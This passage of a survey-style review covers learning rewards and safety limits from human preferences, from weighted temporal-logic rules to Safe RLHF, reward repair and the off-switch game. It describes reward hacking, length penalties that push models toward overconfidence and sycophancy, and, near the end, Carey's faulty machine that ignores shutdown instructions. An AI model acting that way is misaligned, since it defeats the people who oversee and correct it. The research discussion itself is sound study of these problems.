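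These ratings came from a larger model trained to predict votes on Reddit stories, so their reliability depends on that model. Like the verdict-only judges, it gave verdicts without reasoning, and it may have favoured the same kinds of story. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge had the same opening line, which a person would have noticed after reading a few dozen.

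### Rehearsal in a learned simulation

Training or testing a physical machine on a bad reward can cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues present DROPJ, a method that does the risky part in a simulation that a neural network has learned from past recordings. They tried it on a car-racing video game.

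The network learned how the game behaves from 600 recorded drives. A person then drove in the learned simulation for about five minutes, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. Software cut these drives into clips and showed them to the person in pairs. The person said whether each clip was safe and, only if both were, which was better. If just one clip was safe, training treated the preference for it as certain. It treated a preference between two safe clips as only 75 per cent certain, so the reward model learned to give safety more weight. The finished car planned its route by trying random sequences of actions in the learned simulation and choosing the one with the highest learned reward.

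With 500 pairs, which took about 66 minutes to judge, the car spent almost no time on the grass in ten test drives. Without the safety questions, the same method produced a car that spent about 6 per cent of the time on the grass, though it drove faster and scored 2,423 points instead of 2,097. The new car had no accidents during training because all its exploration took place in the simulation. However, the original recordings had to include some unsafe driving for the network to learn what happens off the road. Similarly, a simulation learned only from rooms with sealed bins would be unlikely to show a robot emptying one.

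Rehearsal can also show how hazards interact. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the researchers gave collisions slightly less weight than the other hazards. As expected, the car hit other cars more often, but it also hit more potholes because the collisions pushed it into them.

A learned simulation makes mistakes, and choosing the highest score tends to favor options that benefit from them. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this for robots that handle objects in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. One network generated a video of the probable outcome of each of five short action sequences, and a reward model scored the results. The researchers also ran every sequence in a conventional simulator and rated it with a formula for progress, correctness, handling, stability and safety.

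In 384 test situations, the reward model scored a new sequence above the existing one 310 times, and in 219 of those cases the new sequence was worse. The average rating still rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the improvements were larger than the losses. The generated videos added little. The reward model picked the best of the five sequences 30 per cent of the time without video, 33 per cent with generated videos, and 51 per cent with recordings of what happened in the simulator.

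Kong and colleagues therefore trained a separate program, an auditor, on past cases to detect when a high predicted score was likely to be wrong. They accepted a new sequence only if its score was clearly higher and the auditor rated the risk as low. This cut the number of replacements to 111, of which 59 were worse. A robot policy trained on the selected sequences completed 76.25 per cent of its simulated tasks, compared with 73.25 per cent for one trained on the existing sequences.

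The researchers also tested the auditor on a physical robot arm. The share of selected attempts that completed the task without a collision or other error rose from 35 in 60 to 42 in 60. In this trial, the reward model scored recordings of real attempts, so the result provides little evidence about generated videos. The audit also depends on the researchers' formula. The audit can detect that a prediction was too optimistic, but it can't detect whether the formula weighs handling or safety differently than people would.

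### Predicting the result of training

Instead of simulating the environment, a developer can try to predict what a new reward would do to a language model by using models already trained on other rewards. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from a mathematical result about training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the best model for it gives each answer y a probability proportional to

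π₀(y) × (π₁(y) / π₀(y))^α₁ × (π₂(y) / π₀(y))^α₂ × …

where π₀ is the starting model and π₁, π₂ and so on are the best models for the old rewards.

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in half its answers. A version trained on thumbs-up ratings does so in 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1), and a version trained on accuracy does so in 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2). If a new reward adds these two rewards together, the odds become 4 × ½ = 2, so a chatbot trained on it should flatter in 67 per cent of its answers. Halving the weight on thumbs-up ratings gives odds of √4 × ½ = 1, or 50 per cent. A company could make these predictions before training on the new mixture of rewards.

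Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the weights by scoring a small set of sample answers with the new reward, then compared their predictions with models they had trained. For three mixtures of correctness and brevity in mathematics, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the real result, and the predicted average length was within 15 tokens (short pieces of text). For combinations of larger learned reward models, the predicted model achieved between 78 and 108 per cent of the improvement from actual training.

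Predictions are harder to make for a new reward that isn't a combination of old ones. The method calculates a coverage score, which measures how much of the variation in the new reward's scores the existing models can explain. In tests on 50 such rewards, 3 of the 23 predictions with good coverage failed badly, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. A prediction failed badly if it achieved less than half the improvement and was no closer to the actually trained model than the starting model was.

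Most of these experiments used very small language models, and only the reward changed, not the prompts. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts rare side effects. If none of the sample answers contains a trick like emptying the bin, the prediction can miss it even when the coverage score is high.

### Preferences that no ordinary reward can express

All these tests assume that some reward could capture what the person wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that this is sometimes impossible with the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The paper considers three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each one, some environments have tasks that no such reward can express.

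*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates one of their counterexamples, in which a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states. Suppose the litter robot handles paper and glass in turn, putting each in a left or right bin. Its owner wants the two materials kept apart but doesn't care which goes where. The robot's total is the points for where it puts paper plus the points for where it puts glass.

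Glass must earn more on the right than on the left if paper goes left, and more on the left if paper goes right. A reward can't meet both conditions if its points for glass don't depend on where the paper went. Comparing each acceptable policy with each unacceptable one gives four comparisons, and any reward of this kind gets at most two of them right, however much data it is learned from.

The owner can solve this by having the robot remember where it last put paper and making the reward depend on that. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards used together can pick out any chosen set of policies that do not act at random. Here, one reward could count items in the left bin and another items in the right, and the owner could require some points from each. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*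 (2023) shows that rewards with a built-in memory, and logical rules about sequences of events, can also express a ranking that ordinary rewards cannot. But the logical rules cannot express at least one ranking of policies that an ordinary reward can.

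## How can safety rules hold when people prefer something unsafe?

An engineer can write a logical rule before any learning starts, then use people's preferences to choose only among behaviours that obey it. For example, if the rule requires a car to come to a full stop, a passenger's preference for a rolling stop has no effect on whether the car stops.

This works only when someone can state the rule exactly. Otherwise, developers ask people to label what is unsafe and train the system to respect those labels, which gives much weaker assurance.

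### Preferences inside a rule

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed and position. A rule gives each drive a score, which is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The wider the margin, the further the score is from zero. The score for "A and B" is the lower of the two parts' scores, and the score for "A or B" is the higher. The score for "always A" is the lowest score that A gets at any moment, and the score for "eventually A" is the highest.

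Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies the score of each part, or of each moment, by a positive number before taking the lowest or highest result. The learning algorithm can change only these weights. Suppose a legal approach to the stop sign scores 0.5 and an illegal one scores −0.3. A weight of 0.01 changes the scores to 0.005 and −0.003, and a weight of 100 changes them to 50 and −30. A positive weight never changes a score's sign, so the legal approach always ranks higher. Karagulle and colleagues prove this for any rule in the language.

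The weights still determine which legal approach ranks highest. Suppose a rule requires the car to stay below a speed limit as it approaches the line and to halt before reaching it.

| Approach | Speed margin | Distance margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 0.5 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk, halts well before the line | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
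| Gentle, halts near the line | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Gentle, halts past the line | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.003 |

With equal weights, the brisk approach ranks first. If the passenger prefers the gentle legal approach, the algorithm can match her choice by halving the weight on speed. Even with a weight of 0.01 on distance, which nearly erases that part of the rule, the car that overshoots the line still ranks last.

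When someone prefers behavior that violates a safety rule, no set of weights can reproduce that answer. The algorithm then looks for weights that fit as many of the remaining answers as possible. The weights would fail to match the passenger's 73 votes for the rolling stop, and the car would still come to a full stop.

A full stop requires a speed of exactly zero, so even a perfect stop scores only 0, and multiplying 0 by a weight changes nothing. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replace this part of the rule with a yes-or-no signal worth plus infinity if the car meets the requirement and minus infinity if it doesn't. A rolling stop then scores minus infinity, and the rest of the rule determines how full stops rank against one another.

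### Tests of the method

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people in each of two simulated scenarios, one with a stop sign and one with a pedestrian on a crossing. In each scenario, every person saw fifty pairs of legal drives and chose one drive from each pair. The algorithm tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of a person's pairs, kept the best set and used it to predict the other 15 choices. The researchers compared the method with a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting examples into two classes.

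They then tested safety using one participant's stop-sign answers. They simulated 100 illegal drives, paired each with a legal one, and counted how often each model ranked the legal drive higher.

| Test | Weighted rule | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Choices predicted correctly, pedestrian | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
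| Legal drive ranked higher, after training on legal pairs only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Legal drive ranked higher, after training that included violations | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The rule did not make the predictions less accurate, though differences of a few points mean little with eight people. Because every pair was legal, these figures also leave out anyone who would have preferred to break the rule. Accuracy would fall for such a person, as it should.

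On safety, the two conventional models did worse than chance, even though their inputs included the rule's unweighted score. Their training data contained only legal drives, so nothing in it showed that a negative score was bad. After the researchers added fifty pairs with a violation to the training data, both models did much better on the other fifty. But developers can't always produce realistic violations to train on, and a perfect result on fifty pairs doesn't rule out a mistake on the next one. The proof already guaranteed the weighted rule's 100 per cent score, so the test confirmed only that the software worked as intended.

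Random search can miss the best weights. An exact search is difficult because the weights multiply one another wherever one part of a rule sits inside another. In their 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues use logarithms to turn these products into sums:

log(w₁ × w₂ × score) = log w₁ + log w₂ + log score

Only positive numbers have logarithms, so the software first removes any part of the rule that can't affect the result. For example, if a robot must visit region A or region B and visits only B, its failure to reach A can never determine its score. For paths that break the rule, the software uses the absolute values of the negative scores. Standard solvers can then find the best weights, given enough time.

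One test used a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions, then a third, without entering an unsafe square. The researchers built three sets of preferences from five pairs of paths: an original set, a copy with one answer reversed and a copy with all five reversed. The robot planned a different path for each set, so reversing even one answer could change which path it chose among those that met the requirements.

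The other test did not involve safety. The researchers wrote a formula for a good Formula 1 race, covering starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. They learned its weights from the results of three Italian Grands Prix at Monza, then used them to rank the drivers in the 2025 race. Among drivers who finished, the exact method ordered 92.9 per cent of pairs correctly in the training races, compared with 86.7 per cent for random search. This advantage did not carry over to the 2025 race, where the exact method scored 81.7 per cent and random search 82.5 per cent. The exact method did better than random search when the researchers included drivers who had failed to start or finish (85.3 against 78.8 per cent), but its result for that larger group fell to 64.7 per cent when they left lap times out of the formula. The solver had a four-hour limit, so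 it may not have found the best weights.

The wording of a rule can also prevent a system from learning a harmless preference. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a rule of the form "A and B" and four legal trajectories. Two are extremes, with a wide margin on one part of the rule and a narrow margin on the other, and two are compromises. Changing the weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings. None of the seven puts both extremes above both compromises, so the system can't learn that preference.

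If the engineer writes the rule as "(A and B) or (A and B)", its meaning stays the same, but the extra weights make all 24 rankings possible. Joining the two copies with "and" does not help. So if the weights fit a person's choices badly, the engineer has to find out whether the person was inconsistent or the formula was too rigid. The paper includes a method for checking a formula against a given set of trajectories.

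Engineers can also set limits without scoring anything. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps people eat. Before a bite, software lists requirements that engineers have written, such as that the plate must not hit the drink and the arm must be able to reach its position. Many plans usually meet all of them, and the robot picks one that also suits the user, who may want ketchup or a clear view of the television. When the robot needs to learn more about the user's preferences, it tries plans when it is most uncertain whether the user will like them, but only plans that meet the engineers' requirements.

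In an online study, sixty people judged the robot's choices for five meals. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the personalised choices to those of a version that did not learn. The study covered choices such as sauces and plate positions. It did not test safety, which Silver and colleagues say depends on how well engineers write the requirements.

### Demonstrations with a limit on risk

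Some systems can't rule out a violation altogether, because their actions sometimes have unintended results. An engineer can instead set a limit on its probability. An early example is by Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*. Apprenticeship learning uses inverse reinforcement learning to train a policy that behaves like an expert. Zhou and Li added a safety check to each round of training:

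1. The algorithm learns a reward from the demonstrations and finds the best policy for it.
2. A program called a model checker calculates the probability that this policy reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.
3. If the probability is within the limit, the policy joins a list of safe candidates. If not, the program produces a counterexample, which is a set of paths into unsafe states whose combined probability exceeds the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, a path with a probability of 4 per cent and another with 3 per cent would be enough.
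4. The algorithm adjusts the reward to keep the policy close to the expert and away from the counterexamples, then returns to step 2.

A number k between 0 and 1 sets the balance in step 4. At k = 1, the algorithm only imitates the expert. Each time a policy fails the check, k falls, which gives the counterexamples more weight.

The algorithm needs a safe starting policy, but that policy can be useless, such as standing still. Zhou and Li prove that the final policy stays within the safety limit and matches the expert at least as well as the starting policy does. In the worst case, the algorithm returns the starting policy.

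The first example shows why safe demonstrations are not enough. An agent crossed a grid of 64 squares, and one move in five went in a random direction. The expert's own policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe square, but all 10,000 recorded trips happened to avoid the unsafe squares. Ordinary apprenticeship learning therefore learned where the goal was but not where the danger was, and its policy had an 82.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe square. The new method reduced that risk to 19.0 per cent when the limit was set at 20 per cent, and to 4.2 per cent when it was set at 5 per cent.

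In another test, a cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps by moving left and right. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was well off centre.

| Limit on risk | Risk found by the model checker | Average steps before the pole fell |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary apprenticeship learning) | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
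| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole drop before the cart has moved far. A similar trade-off appeared when a car had to climb a hill within 66 steps without speeding near the top. With ordinary learning, the car took 54 steps on average and had a 69.2 per cent risk of speeding. Limiting the risk to 30 per cent cut it to 18.9 per cent and raised the average to 64 steps. With a limit of 20 per cent, the car met the safety rule but never reached the top, so it failed to do what the demonstrations were meant to teach.

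Zhou and Li did not know the exact mechanics of the cart or the car, so they built a model of each from sampled data and ran the checker on those models. The percentages are risks in the models, and the real risks could be higher if the models are wrong.

More recent work also builds safety limits into the learning. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) turns demonstrations into a diagram of the steps in a task, with a probability for each. It applies the safety constraints before learning begins, which also makes learning much faster. A planner then finds the best trade-offs between several objectives, and the user picks one.

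### Limits learned from people's judgements

For harms that nobody can put into a formula, developers can learn the limit from people as well. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, describe how a method called Safe RLHF does this for language models. People compare answers for quality and separately for harm, and they also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The developer fits a reward model to the judgements of quality and a cost model to the judgements of harm, then trains the language model to get

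the highest average reward, with an average cost of at most b

where b is a limit that the developer chooses. With a single reward, an answer that is helpful enough can make up for any amount of harm. A separate limit is meant to prevent that trade. According to Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, experiments have found that Safe RLHF reduces harmful answers more effectively than ordinary RLHF, with little loss of helpfulness.

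But a limit on the average is looser than a rule that applies to every drive. If a harmful answer scores 1 for harm and a harmless one scores 0, an average limit of 0.01 allows one harmful answer in 100, or 10,000 in a million.

Gong and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF suits robots and cars less well because small errors in its two models add up over a long series of actions. Their method, PreSa, uses neither model. It trains the policy directly on comparisons of how well a machine did its task and on labels marking each clip as safe or unsafe. PreSa treats the policy as a classifier of safe and unsafe clips. The more likely the policy is to take the actions in a clip, compared with a reference policy, the higher the probability that the clip is classified as safe. Training fits the comparisons as well as possible while keeping the average probability of a correct label above a threshold,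 such as 0.95.

The researchers tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, using comparisons and labels that a computer generated from the true rewards and costs. PreSa kept the average cost within the limit on 31 tasks. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to these tasks did so on at most 12, though it often earned more reward.

They also collected real people's judgements of simulated driving at an intersection and on a U-turn. In separate ratings, people who did not know which method had produced each drive judged 85 per cent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 63 per cent for Safe RLHF and 77 per cent for a policy trained on a single overall preference that combined safety with task performance. These results support asking about safety separately, although the evaluation used only ten drives per method, across three training runs. About one in seven of PreSa's drives was still judged unsafe.

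As an alternative, Gong and colleagues deleted every comparison in which somebody preferred an unsafe clip, along with the pairs in which both clips were unsafe. Across eight tasks, the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77, where the limit is 1, and the policies earned almost no reward. Unsafe clips apparently contain useful information about the task, and the labels can separately teach the policy to avoid the danger.

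A learned safety limit depends on accurate labels. When Gong and colleagues randomly reversed 30 per cent of the safety labels, PreSa exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks they tried. On one of these, the cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49.

Errors that all point the same way are worse. Suppose the passenger at the hedge calls a manoeuvre unsafe if she thinks the risk of a collision is above 2 per cent, but she always estimates the risk at a fifth of its real level. She will label everything up to a real risk of 10 per cent as safe. A cost model fitted to her labels will then classify rolling past the hedge as safe, though the real risk is 5 per cent. The same error affects both her preferences and her safety labels, so the limit doesn't stop the car from doing the unsafe thing she prefers.

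Gong and colleagues do prove a result about how far their safety training carries over to new clips. With a probability of at least 1 − τ, the policy's average score for agreeing with the labels differs between the N training clips and new ones by at most

2 × C + √(ln(2/τ) / (2N))

where C measures how flexible the policy is. For 10,000 clips and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is about 0.014, although C may be much larger. Gong and colleagues take the result to mean that a policy that looks safe in training will, with high confidence, stay safe in use. However, the proof assumes that the new clips come from the same source as the old ones, and a newly trained car produces driving of its own. It also concerns agreement with the labels, so it would hold equally well for the passenger's mistaken ones.

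### What a guarantee leaves out

Written rules can also be wrong, but anyone who knows the notation can read a formula and object to it, whereas a cost model's errors are hidden in a neural network. However, few people know the notation. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their method needs experts to write the formulas, and they suggest that language models could translate rules from ordinary language. Someone would then have to check that each formula meant the same thing as the original rule.

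A formula covers only the quantities it mentions. The stop-sign rule in the driving experiment refers only to the car's position and speed, so a car can obey it and still brake so late that a cyclist behind runs into it.

The guarantee also depends on what the car detects. The formula for the pedestrian crossing uses a signal that is true while somebody is crossing. If the camera misses a child, the signal stays false, and the car can drive on without the software registering a violation.

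The proof also doesn't help much when every available option breaks the rule. Suppose a car must either exceed the speed limit, with a score of −0.4, or halt past the line, with a score of −0.3. With equal weights, halting past the line ranks higher. For the passenger who liked the gentle approach, the algorithm had halved the weight on speed, so speeding now scores −0.2 and ranks higher. Her taste in braking would decide which violation the car commits, even though she was only asked about legal drives. An engineer can avoid this by writing a separate rule for emergencies, but only if someone foresees the need for one.

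These problems are manageable for a stop sign, where people broadly agree on the rule and a car can measure most of what matters. They are much harder to manage in conversation. A developer can write an exact rule against printing a customer's card number, but an exact rule against encouraging somebody to stop taking a medicine is difficult to imagine, because the same sentence may be good advice for one person and dangerous for another. Chua and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that developers know every safety constraint in advance.

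One proposed method learns the constraints from good and bad examples. In one bad example, a chatbot gives the wrong capital of France and insults the user. The method infers a reward and a set of costs, then trains a language model to keep each cost below its own limit. In a text-based navigation game, it broke fewer rules than standard training after the danger zones moved. Because danger zones in a game have definite edges, the test gives little evidence about whether the method would recognise harmful advice.

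For offensive language, Chua and colleagues suggest a neural network that takes the conversation so far and scores how likely the next word is to make it toxic. Such a network can make the same kinds of errors as a reward model, and training a chatbot to keep the score low will favour harmful answers to which the network mistakenly gives low scores.

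## What should happen when a learned preference fails a check?

If an engineer has written a rule that the car must stop, the passenger's preference for rolling stops does no harm. Without such a rule, the engineer has to decide what to do when a check shows that the car would make a rolling stop. He can look for a compromise between the passenger's preferences and safety, repair the learned reward, ask her again, or build a car that stays unsure of what she wants and lets her correct it.

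### Looking for a compromise

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a method that represents a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities as conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, then measures how far apart they are. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) builds these networks from preference statements that hold "all else being equal", some of them only under a condition. In the paper's example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements rank all four possible dinners, from fish soup with white wine down to vegetable soup with white wine, without the diner having to say how much better one is than another.

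A stop-sign version also needs only two features: whether the car rolls or stops fully, and whether it approaches gently or briskly. Suppose the safety priorities favour stopping over rolling and a gentle approach over a brisk one. The passenger prefers rolling to stopping. She wants a brisk approach if the car rolls and a gentle one if it stops. Her neighbour cares most about a gentle approach. He prefers rolling after a gentle approach and stopping after a brisk one.

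Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, compare two CP-nets by counting the pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders:

distance = (opposite pairs + p × pairs that only one CP-net ranks) / pairs that at least one CP-net ranks

Here p is at least 0.5 and less than 1. The safety priorities leave one pair unranked, because they do not settle whether a gentle roll is better or worse than a brisk stop. With p at 0.5, the distances from the safety priorities are:

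| Person | Ranking, best first | Opposite pairs | Pairs only one CP-net ranks | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Brisk roll, gentle roll, gentle stop, brisk stop | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neighbour | Gentle roll, gentle stop, brisk stop, brisk roll | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the procedure Rossi and Mattei describe, the system follows a person's preferences if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, it searches the person's ranking for a compromise that meets a second threshold. If the first threshold is 0.3, the passenger's preferences fail the check. The car then checks a brisk roll, a gentle roll and a gentle stop. With a strict second threshold it would choose the gentle stop, and with a looser one the gentle roll, which is still illegal.

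The neighbour's preferences pass the check, so the car takes his favourite option and rolls gently through the stop sign. The distance between his preferences and the safety priorities is small because they agree about most pairs of options, but the car acts only on his favourite. An engineer using this method would need to check the favourite option separately.

Compromise makes more sense for a doctor-recommended diet, another of Rossi and Mattei's examples, because a patient can benefit from following most of it. People may also give up little by compromising. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports an experiment in which conforming to ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the decision makers' own preferences.

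The exact distance is slow to compute because the number of options doubles with each yes-or-no feature. With nine features, Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compute it for one pair of CP-nets, while their approximations took 27 milliseconds. But the approximations were wrong about which of two CP-nets was closer to a third in about 9 and 13 per cent of cases. In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that estimates the distance faster and more accurately, though a developer who relies on it has one more learned component to check.

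### Repairing the reward

The engineer could instead leave her preferences unchanged and subtract points for rolling through the stop sign. Suppose the car loses 1 point for each second of delay, and a full stop takes three seconds longer than rolling. A side street past a school avoids the sign and takes two seconds longer than rolling. The original car rolls. After the engineer subtracts 10 points for a rolling stop, the car loses 2 points on the side street, 3 for a full stop and 10 for a rolling stop, so it drives past the school. A test at the stop sign would show no more rolling stops.

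Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar effect in a language model. Reward models often favour long answers, so developers often penalise length. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to score well on this reward:

repaired reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

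| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed both problems. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages a model from expressing doubt, and reward models already tend to give lower scores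 to answers that express it.

The study also compared 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Sycophantic answers, which took the person's side, were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it did not significantly change sycophancy in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring the repaired reward on a fixed set of answers can't, in general, catch such side effects, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward, the same repair and identical test results, which differ only in the language model at the start of training. In one case the repair succeeds, in another it succeeds but strengthens a different bias, in a third the bias moves and quality does not improve, and in the fourth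 the repair removes something useful. The driving example is similar, since the 10-point penalty works in a town without the side street.

They also prove that a developer can tell these cases apart by comparing models trained on the reward before and after the repair, as long as the comparison covers true quality and the other biases. They recommend trying at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Instead of full training, a developer can use the reward model to pick the best of several answers. This takes less computation, but the test still covers only the biases on the developer's list, so an engineer who did not record how often the car passes the school would miss the detour.

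Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Twelve improved the behaviour of trained or selected models, but their developers did not measure the other biases across a stated list. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. One of these, the method from *One Bias After Another*, removes a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity. It still improved results for four of the five reward models in the new test.

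### Asking the person again

The passenger underestimates the risk at the crossing with the tall hedge, and neither compromise nor repair corrects that belief. An engineer can show her the accident record and ask again, much as hindsight feedback shows people what a piece of advice led to. By her own values, a full stop there is 2 points better than rolling, so if she understands the real risk, she should choose to stop without anyone overruling her.

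But asking takes time and effort, and the machine has to wait for the answer. The online post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* imagines a household robot that asks for approval before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be too annoying to use.

An engineer can estimate whether a question is worth asking. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that the accident record would change the passenger's mind. If it does, she gains 2 points at each crossing, so the average gain from asking is 0.4 points per crossing, which is equivalent to 0.4 seconds of her time. If she needs 30 seconds to read the record and answer, the expected gain makes up for that time after 75 crossings. The question is therefore reasonable for a daily commute but not for a road she will use once.

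Some decisions leave no time to ask a person, such as when a child steps into the road. Others are too complicated for a person to judge. According to the post, people find it hard to evaluate long plans, and a machine that trusts a mistaken approval will learn the wrong thing from it. Breaking the plan into small steps makes each question easier but creates many more questions. The engineer also needs to know the consequences before he can show them, which is difficult for a new crossing because it has no accident record.

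If the passenger understands the risk and still wants to roll, asking again will not help, and an engineer who keeps asking until she gives the answer he wants is no longer consulting her.

### Staying uncertain and deferring

So far the engineer has run the check before the car is in use. Some researchers would rather the machine stayed uncertain about what people want, so that people can keep correcting it. They study this with assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

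*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. At the stop sign, the car could roll, stop, or announce that it is about to roll and give the passenger a chance to stop it.

Suppose the car gives a 70 per cent probability that rolling is worth 3 points to her and a 30 per cent probability that it is worth −5. Stopping is worth 0. If she always answers correctly, the three options are worth:

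roll at once = 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6

stop = 0

propose and wait = 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always decides correctly whether a robot should act, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. This is because she stops the action only when it would be bad for her. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting. The researchers conclude that machines with the right amount of uncertainty about their objectives are safer. Such a robot has a reason to accept correction for as long as it remains unsure, whereas a check before release happens only once.

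The result changes when people make mistakes. If the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 2.1 − 3.6e, so the car should wait only if she is wrong less than about 42 per cent of the time. If the car assigns a 98 per cent probability to rolling being good, that limit falls to about 3 per cent. The car would then ignore a passenger who errs 5 per cent of the time, because it would treat her instruction to stop as a probable mistake.

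Sometimes that is the right response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a general formula:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is how strongly, on average, the person's approval depends on the action's real value, and c is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the person's answers have little to do with the action's value.

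But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between giving a robot too little reason to accept being switched off and making it too inefficient to help.

### When the machine's model is wrong

The proof also assumes that the machine has a sound model of what the person might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it does not. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine score the −50 as +54.

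The faulty machine estimates that the risky action will gain at least 2 points, so nothing the person says can make the safe action or a shutdown score higher. In 5 per cent of cases the machine is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points. The other cases can raise it by at most 1.45 points, so she would be better off without the machine, whatever instructions she gives.

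Carey proposes instead hard-coding the shutdown so that it works regardless of what the machine has inferred. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 points on average. This protection fails if the machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown creates other problems. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down when nobody wants it to. If the reward exactly offsets what the machine would lose by shutting down, it will avoid the switch for even a slight benefit.

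*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether deference based on uncertainty is a strength or a flaw. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an adviser to the project replies that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the researchers behind assistance games never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did list faulty models as a subject for future work. Other comments suggest giving the machine many possible models of the person, so it is less likely to become certain of a wrong one.

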